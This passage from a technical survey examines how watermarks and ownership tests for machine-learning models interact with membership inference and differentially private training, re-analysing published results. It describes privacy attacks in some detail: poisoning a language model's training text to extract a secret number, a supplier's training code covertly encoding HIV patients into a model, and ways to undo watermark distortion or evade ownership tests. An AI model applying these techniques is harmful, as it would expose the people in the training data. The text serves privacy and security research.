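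The analogy is weaker still for the other attacks. According to the same survey, overfitting has no clear effect on attribute inference and seems to make distribution inference harder, so more overfitting doesn't imply a greater leak from these attacks. Tramèr and colleagues showed that poisoning the training data can help an attacker infer attributes. On a census dataset, adding altered copies of known records let their attack correctly infer the gender of 30 times as many people at a low false-positive rate. They also put 64 poisoned sentences in a language model's training text, which cut the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230. In both cases the attacker designed the poison for the particular secret, which an owner planting a watermark would not do.

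Model inversion may threaten triggers more than it threatens ordinary records. Jia's and Lv's groups both tried to reconstruct triggers and got poor likenesses. Those results are mildly reassuring for an owner whose triggers are private pictures, but neither group set out to test privacy.

A proper membership test would not be difficult to design. A researcher would train many pairs of models, each pair on the same random half of a dataset, with triggers added for only one of the two. They would then run a membership inference attack on both models for every ordinary record, and report results separately for records that resemble a trigger, records from the classes the triggers came from, and all other records. They would also need comparison models trained with correctly labeled extra examples, to separate the effect of wrong labels from that of extra training.

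The test would need many pairs of models. With 25,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means only 25 false alarms, and that number would vary by chance by about five in either direction. Testing a single pair could therefore miss a real leak or indicate one that isn't there. Training many models is manageable for CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and colleagues trained 128 for each experiment, but it would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

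### Watermarks in a language model's word choices

Some watermarks seem to make membership inference harder. They mark the text a language model writes so that readers can later check whether a machine wrote it. Unlike trigger watermarks, they don't require the owner to retrain the model or plant wrong answers. At each step, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the provider adds a fixed bonus $\delta$ to the scores of the green words before choosing the next word. A text with unusually many green words probably came from the model.

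*Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation and Hide Training Data?* (Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects attempts to find out which texts a model trained on. The attacks use the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a text, and the bonus distorts those probabilities. Across four attacks and five models, every AUC fell. The largest of these drops is reported as 14.2 percentage points, for an attack that compares a text with its lower-case version, although the two scores in the same table (68.2% and 55.4%) differ by only 12.8. Half of the 20 drops were 3.1 points or less, and many of these were no larger than the variation between different random choices of green words. The AUC of a further attack, which uses a smaller model for comparison, fell by up to 16.4 points.

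These tests used a very strong watermark. Its bonus of $\delta=10$ multiplies the odds of a green word against a red one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Weaker bonuses generally had smaller effects.

The model still remembers its training texts as well as before, so an attacker who knows the rule can undo part of the distortion. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues adapted an attack that averages the least probable words in a text. If $p(t)$ is the probability that the watermarked model gives to word $t$, the adapted attack uses

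$$
p'(t)=
\begin{cases}
p(t)\,e^{-\delta} & \text{if } t \text{ is green},\\
p(t) & \text{if } t \text{ is red}.
\end{cases}
$$

This removes the bonus but not the change in the total by which the model divides all its scores. If that total is about the same at every step, it shifts all texts equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The adapted attack did better than the original in 95% of cases, by up to 4.8 points. On the longest texts, the watermark had lowered the AUC for the Llama-13B model from 72.9% to 70.4%, and the adapted attack raised it to 72.4%.

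Wen and colleagues tested the same type of watermark on their poisoned language model. It reduced the share of targeted members found at a false-positive rate of 1% from 87.4% to 71.3%. Their attack did not try to correct for the watermark. They call the reduction slight, which understates it, but the attack still found most of the targeted members.

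## Ownership tests that are also membership tests

An owner runs a membership inference attack on a model to prove that it learned from certain records. With trigger watermarks, any leak of information about ordinary training records is a side effect. Other ownership tests depend on such a leak, and a few create one deliberately.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' scans and later finds a suspicious copy online. It shows that the copy fits those scans unusually well and concludes that someone stole its model. An insurer with one patient's scan could run the same test and learn that the patient attended the hospital. Whether the test protects or exposes people depends on who can run it and whose records it reveals. A secret key can prevent the insurer from running the test, but the hospital is still using its patients' membership in the training data to protect its own property.

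### Writing membership into a model

Song and Shokri (2020), in *Robust Membership Encoding*, presented a single algorithm both as a watermark and as an attack. The training program picks a subset of the training data and teaches the model to represent those records differently from all others. A second, much smaller classifier, the discriminator, looks at some of the model's internal activations and guesses whether an input belongs to the subset. Both networks learn to reduce its errors:

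$$
L_{\text{enc}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[z_i\log d_\phi(h_\theta(x_i))+(1-z_i)\log\big(1-d_\phi(h_\theta(x_i))\big)\Big].
$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 for the chosen records and 0 for the others, $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the list of activations, and $d_\phi$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the record was chosen. If outsiders can only query the model, $h_\theta$ is instead the logarithm of the model's output probabilities. Training alternates between this loss and the ordinary classification loss.

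Only the main model leaves the training platform, so the key holder has to rebuild the discriminator. The key is the seed for a random generator that produces 1,000 artificial inputs in two clusters. During training, one cluster counts as chosen and the other as not chosen. Afterwards, the key holder generates the same inputs again, runs them through the model, and trains a new discriminator on the activations. The new discriminator can then classify any real record as chosen or not chosen.

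In the tests below, the program encoded a fifth of the training data. Precision is the share of flagged records that were encoded, and recall is the share of encoded records that the test flags.

| Data and access | Accuracy without encoding | Accuracy with encoding | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records, weights | 97.85% | 97.82% | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), weights | 92.10% | 91.85% | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
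| CIFAR-10 (VGG), weights | 90.16% | 89.67% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG), queries only | 90.16% | 85.92% | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The researchers compared encoded records with test records. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 of each, so the ResNet's precision of 0.83 means the test wrongly flagged about 2,000 test pictures, or 20%. A flag on one picture is therefore weak evidence, but an owner who submits 100 encoded pictures would see about 98 flagged, compared with about 20 for an unrelated set of the same size. The hospital result is more worrying for individuals because the test wrongly flagged only about 2% of the test records.

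When the encoding used internal activations, the model's ordinary loss was the same for encoded records as for the rest of the training data, so a client would not detect the encoding by comparing the two groups' losses.

In the attack scenario, a client company runs a supplier's training program on a secure platform. The program can't send data out, but it can encode information in the model, which the client later publishes or sells. The supplier could encode the patients with HIV, for example, and later check whether a particular person is among them. An incomplete record may be enough for this check. The test on the VGG model's activations still had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.67 when the central 8 by 8 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture were missing. The supplier could also try every possible value of a missing field and keep the one with the highest score.

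When used as a watermark, the scheme relies on a trusted service that holds the owner's key and tests the records a claimant submits. The owner must register the key in advance, as with a trigger set. Otherwise, a false claimant could pick any seed and submit whatever records the resulting discriminator flags.

The key may protect less than it seems to. Song and Shokri plotted the activations and found that those of encoded records were clearly separate from the rest. Someone who had the weights and knew a few dozen encoded records could probably train a discriminator on them without the seed, though the researchers didn't test this. The seed is also in the training program, so a client who reads the code before running it would find both the key and the extra loss.

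### Marks added by the people in the data

Individuals can mark their data before publishing it and later test whether a company trained on it. *Membership Inference via Backdooring* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2022) does this with an ordinary backdoor. The data owner stamps a faint white square, the trigger, on a few pictures and gives them a chosen label. The test counts how often a suspect model gives that label to new stamped pictures.

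If a share $a$ of $m$ answers match and a clean model would match a share $\beta=1/K$ in a task with $K$ classes, the owner claims that the model used the data when

$$
\sqrt{m-1}\,(a-\beta)>t\,\sqrt{a-a^2}.
$$

The number $t$ comes from the t-distribution and is about 1.70 for 30 queries at the 5% level. With ten classes, the owner needs eight matches out of 30.

With 50 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures marked, the model gave the chosen label to 39.6% of stamped test pictures, compared with 9.9% without the owner's data. Marking 157 of 157,859 shopping records gave a rate of 87.2%, compared with 0.1%. The rate varied with the choice of label, and one label reached only 26.6% on CIFAR-10. The researchers count this as a success because it is above the threshold, but with a true rate that low, a test of 30 queries would find fewer than eight matches more than 40% of the time.

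Many people who post photographs can't choose the labels a company will give them, so Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *Anonymity Unveiled*, designed MembershipTracker to work without changing the labels. Each user blends a random pattern of coloured stripes into their pictures at 30% strength and adds a little computer-generated texture. The unusual pattern makes a model trained on the pictures memorise them.

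The user then tests all of their pictures together. For $k$ pictures, the test statistic is the average loss,

$$
\bar L(U)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell\big(f(x_j),y_j\big),
$$

and the user claims that the company trained on the pictures if this average is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the user gives other people's pictures random stripes of their own and measures the same average for thousands of simulated users.

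On CIFAR-100, testing single unmarked pictures identified 1.28% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Marking the pictures with stripes raised the detection rate to 16.44%, and adding texture raised it to 57.8%. Averaging over each user's 25 pictures raised it to 100%.

Chen and Pattabiraman report 100% detection on five smaller datasets and on ImageNet, with no false positives among 5,000 simulated users. Even if those users had been independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.06% (at 95% confidence), and they were not fully independent because the researchers reused pictures.

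Each user marked 0.005% to 0.1% of the training set. In the main ImageNet test, 1,000 users marked 125 pictures each, so almost a tenth of the 1.28 million pictures carried a mark. Detection stayed at 100% when each user marked 63 pictures, but with 32 it fell to a little over 75% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The method works even when the service returns only a label. The CIFAR-100 model correctly classified all of the members' marked pictures but only 22% of the non-members'. The method's main weakness is fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 20,000 clean pictures had no effect with one marked user, but with 25, a threshold loose enough to catch them all also flagged 42.84% of non-members. The model lost no accuracy, so a company that suspects marked data has good reason to fine-tune.

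The two methods differ in what an outsider could learn:

| | Hu, Salcic and colleagues | Chen and Pattabiraman |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the data | Faint square and a new label | Stripes and texture, same label |
| Inputs used in the test | New pictures with the square | The user's own marked pictures |
| What a positive result shows | The model learned the trigger | The model memorised this set of pictures |
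| What an outsider needs | The trigger and its label | Copies of the marked pictures |

Someone who discovers the square can learn that a model used the owner's marked data, but the result doesn't identify any one picture. The square appears in the same place on every marked picture, so someone who collects enough of them might well find it.

MembershipTracker has no comparable secret once the pictures are public. Anyone who downloads them can calculate the average loss and simulate other users. Chen and Pattabiraman acknowledge that marked pictures become easier for any party to identify, and advise people to use the tool only if they don't want companies to train on their data and don't mind others learning that it was used. This advice is reasonable for holiday photographs, but users can't predict which models will train on a picture. Being in the training set of a model for skin disease,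 for example, may reveal more than the picture itself.

People who don't mark their pictures are also at some risk, because averaging works without marks. When each user had 15 unmarked pictures in the CIFAR-100 training set, a threshold that identified every member wrongly flagged only 0.34% of non-members. With five unmarked pictures per user, it flagged 7.18%, compared with 0.64% when the pictures were marked. This model was only about 66% accurate on new pictures, and one that generalised better would probably leak less information about membership.

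### Fingerprints that nobody planted

If models already reveal which examples they were trained on, an owner can use that leak as a fingerprint. This does not reduce accuracy, and there is no trigger for a thief to remove.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *VeriDIP*, run a membership inference attack on $n$ of the owner's training records and $n$ records from the general population. The fingerprint $F$ is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which should be close to zero for an unrelated model. The p-value is approximately

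$$
p=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{F\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}}\right),
$$

where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ measure how much the attack's output varies within each group and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. A model that leaks half as much therefore requires four times as many records.

Models that generalise well leak very little, so the researchers looked for the records that leak most. They trained 100 shadow models and compared each record's loss in the models trained with it and the models trained without it. The table shows how many records the owner had to reveal to identify an extracted surrogate at the 1% level. The last two columns are for models trained with differential privacy.

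| Dataset | Random records | Most exposed records | Most exposed, $\varepsilon=1$ | Most exposed, $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clothing pictures | 75 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Census records | 800 | 6 | 25 | 35 |
| Health insurance records | 2,500 | 28 | 55 | 175 |

Using the records that work best as ownership evidence creates a privacy risk. They belong to the people whose membership in the training data is easiest to detect, and the model owner has to show them to whoever checks the claim.

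The surrogate results are also weaker evidence than they appear. In these tests, the thief used 40% of the owner's training records to make the surrogate, so it may have memorised those records directly without inheriting anything from the stolen model.

*Membership is Ownership* shows what can happen when the thief uses other data. Its test for diffusion models adds noise to a picture, has the model remove the noise in one step to produce $\hat x_0$, and measures the error per pixel value:

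$$
e_t(x)=\frac{\lVert x-\hat x_0\rVert_2^2}{H\,W\,C}.
$$

$H$, $W$ and $C$ are the picture's height, width and number of colour channels, and $t$ is the noise level. The error tends to be lower for training pictures. The verifier measures the error at 50 noise levels, takes the 25th percentile, and compares it with the value a separate network predicts for a picture the model has never seen.

The owner keeps part of the training set secret as evidence (5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images). The test requires the suspect model to recognise more of these images than chance would explain ($p < 10^{-6}$), and the owner's own model to reconstruct them much better than public reference models do. Brief fine-tuning and small random changes to the weights barely weakened the signal. But the test failed completely on a student model trained from scratch on 50,000 images generated by the stolen model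 (AUC 0.492).

Some of the evidence for the second condition is doubtful. One reference model is a public model trained on CIFAR-10, the dataset that also supplied the evidence pictures. *Membership is Ownership* describes the model's training set and the evidence pictures as disjoint, but doesn't explain how the pictures were kept out of training. If they overlap, the difference between the models can't be due to memorisation alone.

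A rival claimant may not need the owner's secret evidence set to pass the first condition. *Membership is Ownership* calculates that nobody could guess exactly which 5,000 pictures the owner chose, but the model has presumably memorised its other training pictures just as well, so anyone with a few thousand of those could also pass. That might include a former employee or the company that supplied the data.

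The test's high detection rates also reveal a serious privacy leak. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 75.3% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. For versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 1,000 private pictures, it identified between 86% and 91%. If such a model's weights are public, someone with a photograph and similar pictures to calibrate the test can check whether that photograph was in the training data.

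### Better privacy, weaker evidence

Differential privacy should weaken any fingerprint made of membership leakage. Its limit on the true-positive rate means that the fingerprint can be no larger than

$$
F\le (e^\varepsilon-1)\,\text{FPR}+\delta\le e^\varepsilon-1+\delta .
$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the limit is about 0.105. Hu, Lu and colleagues calculate that an owner who reveals ten CIFAR-10 records at this level can't get a p-value below 0.156. By the same formula, about 53 records could in principle reach 0.01. In their experiments, they could not identify any of the models trained at this level, and the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell by ten points to 76.7%.

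The paper concludes that the test works on any private model that is still useful, citing the results at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1$. But the CIFAR-10 results look too good for a model with $\varepsilon=0.5$. At that setting, a test using one record can succeed at most $e^{0.5}$ times as often as it gives a false alarm. For five records, the limit is $e^{2.5}$, or about 12 times, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate could succeed at most about 12% of the time. Yet with five records, the reported p-value for the owner's own model averaged around $10^{-4}$.

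Either the training gave less privacy than the researchers calculated, or the normal approximation exaggerates the evidence from so few records. The small loss of accuracy points to the first explanation. Their CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.3 points at $\varepsilon=0.5$, with a noise multiplier (the amount of noise relative to the clipping limit) of 4.1. Chen and Pattabiraman's CIFAR-100 model lost 16 points with a multiplier of only 0.3. The tasks differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

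Differential privacy is much less effective against a test that combines many records. Hu, Salcic and colleagues argue that it wouldn't stop their method, because it hides the influence of one record and the owner marks dozens. They did not test this, but the arithmetic supports it. For 25 records at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the factor is $e^{12.5}$, or roughly 270,000, which is too large to limit the test in practice.

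Chen and Pattabiraman tested their method with DP-SGD. The last column shows how many non-members the test flags when its threshold is loose enough to flag every member.

| Noise multiplier | Model accuracy | Non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No DP-SGD | 66.34% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 60.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 54.70% | 0.38% |
| 0.3 | 50.03% | 3.10% |

At the lowest noise level, a test of single pictures wrongly flagged 47.22% of non-members as members, so even very weak noise can hide individual pictures while leaving the set exposed. But these noise multipliers are far too small to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, and the experiment doesn't show what strong private training would do.

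*Membership is Ownership* does not test private training, but its numbers allow an estimate of the effect. With 5,000 evidence pictures and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, chance would produce about five hits, and 20 are enough to bring the p-value below $10^{-6}$. The unprotected CIFAR-10 model gives over 3,700. Differential privacy would still allow an average of up to about 100 hits at $\varepsilon=3$, but only 14 at $\varepsilon=1$, where the test would usually fall short of the 20 it needs. Private training could therefore hide nearly every individual picture and still leave the owner enough evidence, if the privacy guarantee is loose enough and the evidence set is large.

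### Keyed and keyless tests for text

*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) compares tests for language models that need a secret key with tests that don't. In the keyed version, the data owner has a language model paraphrase their documents with a green-word watermark. A model trained on the paraphrases picks up a slight preference for the green words. To test a suspect model, the owner feeds it the documents and counts how often its most likely next word is green. The keyless tests only check whether the model's loss on the original documents is unusually low.

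To get a p-value for the keyed test, the owner repeats the count with a large number of random keys. If the real key ranks $r$-th among $M$ keys, then

$$
p=\frac{r}{M}.
$$

The researchers used a million keys, so the smallest possible p-value is one in a million.

The researchers divided 1,500 fictional documents into groups, each with its own key, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on some of them and ordinary text. With 16 groups and one pass through the documents, the keyed test had an AUC of 0.57, close to guessing, while a simple loss test had an AUC of 0.98. The keyed test reached 0.84 after four passes and was almost perfect after eight. The loss test was perfect from the second pass on.

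The gap remained in longer training runs of ten billion tokens. One pass through the marked documents, about 0.005% of the training text, left no detectable watermark, but the loss tests still worked almost perfectly. The keyed test clearly separated marked from unmarked models only when the model started from random weights and saw the documents at least eight times. Each training schedule had only two marked and two unmarked models, so these results are rough.

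Some keys also scored high on models that were not trained on the marked documents. The p-value is valid on average over randomly chosen keys, but an owner with one of these keys could wrongly accuse one company after another. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest testing keys on clean models first and keeping one that scores low.

The loss tests are more sensitive, but they need the model's loss values and either similar documents that it wasn't trained on or a set of reference models. The keyed test needs none of these, but it needs the model's prediction for every word of the documents. It suits an owner who has to justify an accusation and has no trustworthy data for comparison.

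The secret key does not keep a document's membership private. A model can still fit text that was paraphrased with a watermark, so someone who has the document and enough access to the model can run a loss test without the key.

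## Combining ownership proof with private training

An owner might want to plant a trigger watermark in a model trained with differential privacy, to be able to prove ownership and protect the training data. The watermark doesn't have to reveal anything about ordinary training records, but the model must memorise the triggers, and private training works by limiting memorisation.

Developers now train large models privately too, such as VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with differential privacy (*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, 2026). The protection can be very strong. In *DIME* (2026), five membership inference attacks on an image generator trained on 1,000 portraits had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.87. With DP-SGD, the AUCs all dropped to between 0.48 and 0.53, whether $\varepsilon$ was 1, 4 or 10. Part of the drop may be because a generator trained on so few pictures with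 so much noise learns little about faces.

### How DP-SGD limits a trigger

Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights accordingly. DP-SGD changes this in two ways:

1. It computes each example's gradient separately and shortens any that is longer than a limit $C$.
2. It adds up the shortened gradients, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and only then divides by the batch size $B$.

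The update is therefore

$$
\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right],
$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ and $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.

A trigger tends to have a large gradient because everything else the model has learned supports a different label. If its gradient has length 20 and the clipping limit is 1, clipping cuts the trigger's influence to a twentieth.

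The noise then hides much of what remains. If training takes 50,000 steps, with about 100 of 50,000 examples in each batch, a trigger appears about 100 times. It can therefore push the weights at most 100 units in the direction that fits its label (counting in multiples of $C$, before the division by $B$). With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in that direction adds up to about $\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx 224$ units. The push from a single ordinary picture is limited in the same way, but similar pictures push in a shared direction. If 5,000 pictures of cats each contribute just a hundredth of a unit per appearance in that direction, together they push 5,000 units. Adi's abstract images have unrelated contents and random labels, so their contributions can't add up in this way.

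*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) planted artificial examples, called canaries, in the training data to measure how much a model memorises. It still detected memorisation when training used very little noise, with a noise multiplier of 1/256. In the example above, that multiplier would reduce the noise from 224 units to less than 1, but it would give only a very weak privacy guarantee.

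Differential privacy permits a stronger watermark than DP-SGD seems to produce. Suppose each trigger appears once in the training data, with a label drawn at random from ten. A model trained without the trigger matches that label 10% of the time. By the definition of differential privacy, a model trained with the trigger can match it at most about 96% of the time at $\varepsilon=3$, 27% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 16% at $\varepsilon=0.5$. An owner with 100 triggers needs 21 matches to rule out guessing at the 0.1% level, so even $\varepsilon=1$ allows a usable watermark in principle, though real training may not reach these limits.

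### Triggers under private training

Szyller and Asokan tested this in a study for which they trained over 1,000 models. They gave each watermarked model 100 triggers from an unrelated dataset: clothing for the digit classifier, digits for the clothing classifier, and traffic signs for CIFAR-10. They trained the private models with $\varepsilon=3$ and a clipping limit of 1. The table shows averages over ten runs for the private, watermarked models and five for the others. The last column is for a modified method described below.

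| Dataset | Test accuracy, no protection | Test accuracy, private and marked | Watermark accuracy, ordinary training | Watermark accuracy, private training | Watermark accuracy, triggers trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99% | 97% | 97% | 36% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91% | 86% | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 38% | 97% | 12% | 67% |

Szyller and Asokan say that two protections conflict if combining them lowers watermark accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. By this standard, private training conflicts with the watermark on all three datasets. By the binomial test, however, the owner of the digit or clothing classifier could still identify a copy. An unrelated ten-class model would match 36 or more of 100 random labels about three times in a trillion, and 30 or more about once in 40 million. On CIFAR-10 the watermark is useless, because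 an unrelated model would match 12 or more labels about 30% of the time.

The weaker watermarks are less dependable, though. The clothing classifier's score had a standard deviation of five points between runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 3% of such models would have fewer than the 21 matches the owner needs. A thief would also have fewer matches to remove. On the digit classifier, losing 16 matches would defeat the test, compared with 77 on the model trained without privacy. Szyller and Asokan did not run removal attacks on the private models.

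The CIFAR-10 result provides little evidence about models worth stealing, because the private model was only 38% accurate even without a watermark. The training had largely failed at its main task too. Szyller and Asokan chose a network that could support all the ownership tests they wanted to compare, and they acknowledge that other private methods are more accurate. One of these trains a small classifier on features from a fixed mathematical transformation, but they argue that it is too small to hold a watermark. They also left out models pre-trained on public data, which they consider unrealistic for hospitals and banks, so their results don't show what would happen in a large pre-trained model.

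Adjusting the settings helped only a little. A larger $\varepsilon$ raised watermark accuracy slightly, but never to 50%. Using 100 triggers instead of 25 improved it more clearly. Adding triggers would also make the statistical test easier to pass, but if watermark accuracy stayed at 12%, the owner would need about 2,150 triggers for an even chance of passing at the 0.1% level.

### Training the triggers separately

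The remedy that worked was to train on the ordinary data with DP-SGD and on the triggers normally, with a separate optimiser. Watermark accuracy returned to its original level on the digit and clothing datasets. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 67%, which Szyller and Asokan still count as a conflict, although scoring that high by chance is practically impossible.

They ask whether a model trained this way is still private, since half of the procedure no longer limits how much a single example can change the weights. They point out that researchers already accept normal pre-training on public data followed by private training, and suggest that the triggers might not matter for privacy.

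A stronger answer follows from how the guarantee works. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* describes the usual analysis as a game. DP-SGD performs one update on one of two datasets that differ in a single person, and an adversary who knows both datasets tries to tell from the update which one it used. The analysis limits the adversary's success in each round and combines these limits over all the rounds. It assumes that the adversary sees every update, so nothing that the owner does to the weights between rounds can reveal more, provided it doesn't use the private data. One combined step is

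$$
\theta_{t+1}=h_T\big(\theta_t-\eta\,\tilde g_t\big),
$$

where $\tilde g_t$ is the private update, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h_T$ is a normal training step on the trigger set $T$. The step $h_T$ sees only the triggers and weights that are already private. The ordinary records therefore keep the same $\varepsilon$, however thoroughly the model memorises the triggers.

This argument holds only if the owner chooses the triggers without using private records. Szyller and Asokan's triggers meet this condition because they come from other datasets. A hospital that uses a patient's scan as a trigger gives that patient no protection, even if it stamps a pattern on the scan, because the rest of the image is still the patient's. The trigger step also must not use statistics from a batch of private images, as some network layers do during training.

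If the owner instead trains on everything with DP-SGD, copying a private picture to make a trigger still weakens the guarantee, because the patient affects two training examples. An $\varepsilon$ of 3 per example becomes 6 per patient, which raises the limit on the ratio of true to false positives from about 20 to about 400. The owner could avoid this by stamping the original and leaving out the clean version.

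*DAWN* can avoid the problem without special training because it plants triggers in a query service's answers, not in the owner's model. The owner can train the model privately and then change a few of the answers the service returns. If those changes depend only on the model's outputs and a secret key, they can't reveal more about the training data than the model already does. However, this would identify only surrogate models trained on the answers, not a stolen copy of the model file.

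Another option is to put the mark in the weights. *PoLO* (2025) does this to prove both who owns a model and that the owner did the work of training it. Before showing the model to a verifier, the owner adds noise to the unmarked weights to make membership inference harder. The marked weights were also shaped by training on private data but get no noise, so the noise alone doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that DP-SGD does.

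### Marks that private training leaves in place

Szyller and Asokan also tested radioactive data, a dataset watermark that keeps every label correct. The data owner makes changes too small to see in some of the pictures, here 10% of them, so that their features move in a few chosen directions. A model trained on these pictures becomes better at classifying pictures with the same changes. To test a suspect model $f$, the owner compares its loss on a clean picture $x$ and on the marked version $x'$ and averages the difference over $n$ pictures:

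$$
r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,x',y)}\Big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)-\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].
$$

A clearly positive $r$ suggests that the model trained on the marked data. Szyller and Asokan required at least 0.01.

| Dataset | $r$, ordinary training | $r$, DP-SGD | $r$, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.284 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.191 | 0.11 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.202 | 0.19 | 0.003 |

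The mark survived private training because many marked pictures push the weights in the same direction, like the cats in the example above. As with other tests that combine many records, the mark's survival doesn't contradict the privacy guarantee. It suggests that Zhang's stamped pattern, which gives every trigger the same label, would survive DP-SGD better than Adi's random labels, especially if the owner stamped many pictures.

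Adversarial training, which replaces each training picture with an adversarial version, erased the radioactive mark. The mark consists of small, carefully chosen changes to pictures, which adversarial training teaches a model to ignore. Neither training on the marked pictures separately nor marking up to 35% of the data preserved the mark.

Dataset inference tests ownership without adding a watermark to the model. It measures how far the owner's training pictures are from the model's decision boundary by changing each picture step by step until its label changes. A small classifier learns how these distances differ between training pictures and new ones, and a statistical test checks whether the suspect model shows the same difference. The p-value stayed at or below $10^{-30}$ with DP-SGD and with adversarial training, so the method seemed compatible with both.

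The test also flags models that were not trained on the owner's data. Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 into two random halves and trained a model on each. The test gave a p-value of $10^{-23}$ for the owner's model and $10^{-12}$ for the other, which was trained on none of the owner's half. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) confirms these false positives in theory and in experiments, and recommends the method only for owners who are certain their data come from a unique source. This may also explain why private training had no effect, since hiding individual records won't stop a test that partly detects the kind of data a model was trained on.

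The same paper warns that the method may be unsuitable where records must stay private, as in healthcare, because the owner has to reveal some of them. It also reports that a thief can evade the test by adversarially training the stolen model, which lowers its accuracy by 6 to 13 points. Szyller and Asokan's result doesn't rule this out, because they studied adversarial training as the owner's choice, not as an attack.

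### Watermarks and adversarial training

Combining a trigger watermark with adversarial training caused the opposite problem. Watermark accuracy was at least 97%, but the model became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples that the model still classified correctly.

| Dataset | No watermark | With 100 triggers | With triggers trained separately |
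|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 88% | 89% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69% | 51% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 65% | 69% |

The result surprised Szyller and Asokan because they had chosen triggers that look nothing like the ordinary data. They suspect that the network still treats the two as similar, so the triggers' random labels give an attacker wrong answers to aim for, much like the shortcuts that Zhu and colleagues later described. This may not explain all of the CIFAR-10 drop, because ordinary accuracy also fell, from 88% to 78%, and a model that classifies fewer clean pictures correctly has fewer to defend.

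Using 25 triggers instead of 100 made the model more robust and ended the conflict on MNIST, but not on the other two datasets. Szyller and Asokan object that using fewer triggers weakens the evidence, because the probability of a coincidental match on CIFAR-10 rises from $10^{-92}$ to $10^{-18}$, but either probability is far lower than any dispute would require. The more serious drawback is that a watermark with fewer triggers can withstand less damage. An owner with 25 triggers needs nine matches, or 36%, to pass at the 0.1% level, compared with 21% for an owner with 100.

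### Predicting which protections conflict

Testing every combination of protections would take too many models, so researchers have looked for causes that many combinations share. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan list factors that affect overfitting and memorisation and record whether each one helps or hinders a given defence or attack. A larger model, or a dataset with many rare kinds of example, makes triggers easier to memorise but also makes private training harder and membership inference easier. An owner who changes either factor to strengthen the watermark should therefore expect private training to become harder.

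DP-SGD does not distinguish triggers from unusual but genuine records. The same survey reports that private training lowers accuracy most for underrepresented groups, whose records tend to have large gradients. A hospital that relies on DP-SGD to suppress a watermark, or any other planted behaviour, may also lose accuracy on patients with rare diseases.

The survey is less clear about whether DP-SGD reliably stops poisoning. Some of the papers it covers attribute the suppression of poisoned examples to the privacy mechanism, while others attribute it to particular choices of clipping limit and noise. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan acknowledge that the factors are correlations, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than as a substitute for testing.

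*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into a short procedure called Def\Con. For two defences that act at different stages, it predicts a conflict if the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one reduces. A trigger watermark conflicts with DP-SGD under this rule because it relies on the model's vulnerability to backdoors, which DP-SGD reduces. The procedure predicts no conflict between DP-SGD and dataset inference, because DP-SGD comes first and does not rely on a weakness that dataset inference reduces. If both defences act at the same stage, it predicts a conflict when the second changes the whole model or dataset, because this may overwrite the first.

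The procedure had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs) of 90% on eight combinations from earlier work and 86% on 30 new ones. The second figure is better evidence because Duddu, Zhang and Asokan designed the procedure using earlier work, and six of the eight combinations came from Szyller and Asokan's study. The procedure's only mistake among the eight was to predict a conflict between radioactive data and DP-SGD. The marked pictures are similar enough to ordinary ones that DP-SGD leaves their effect in place.

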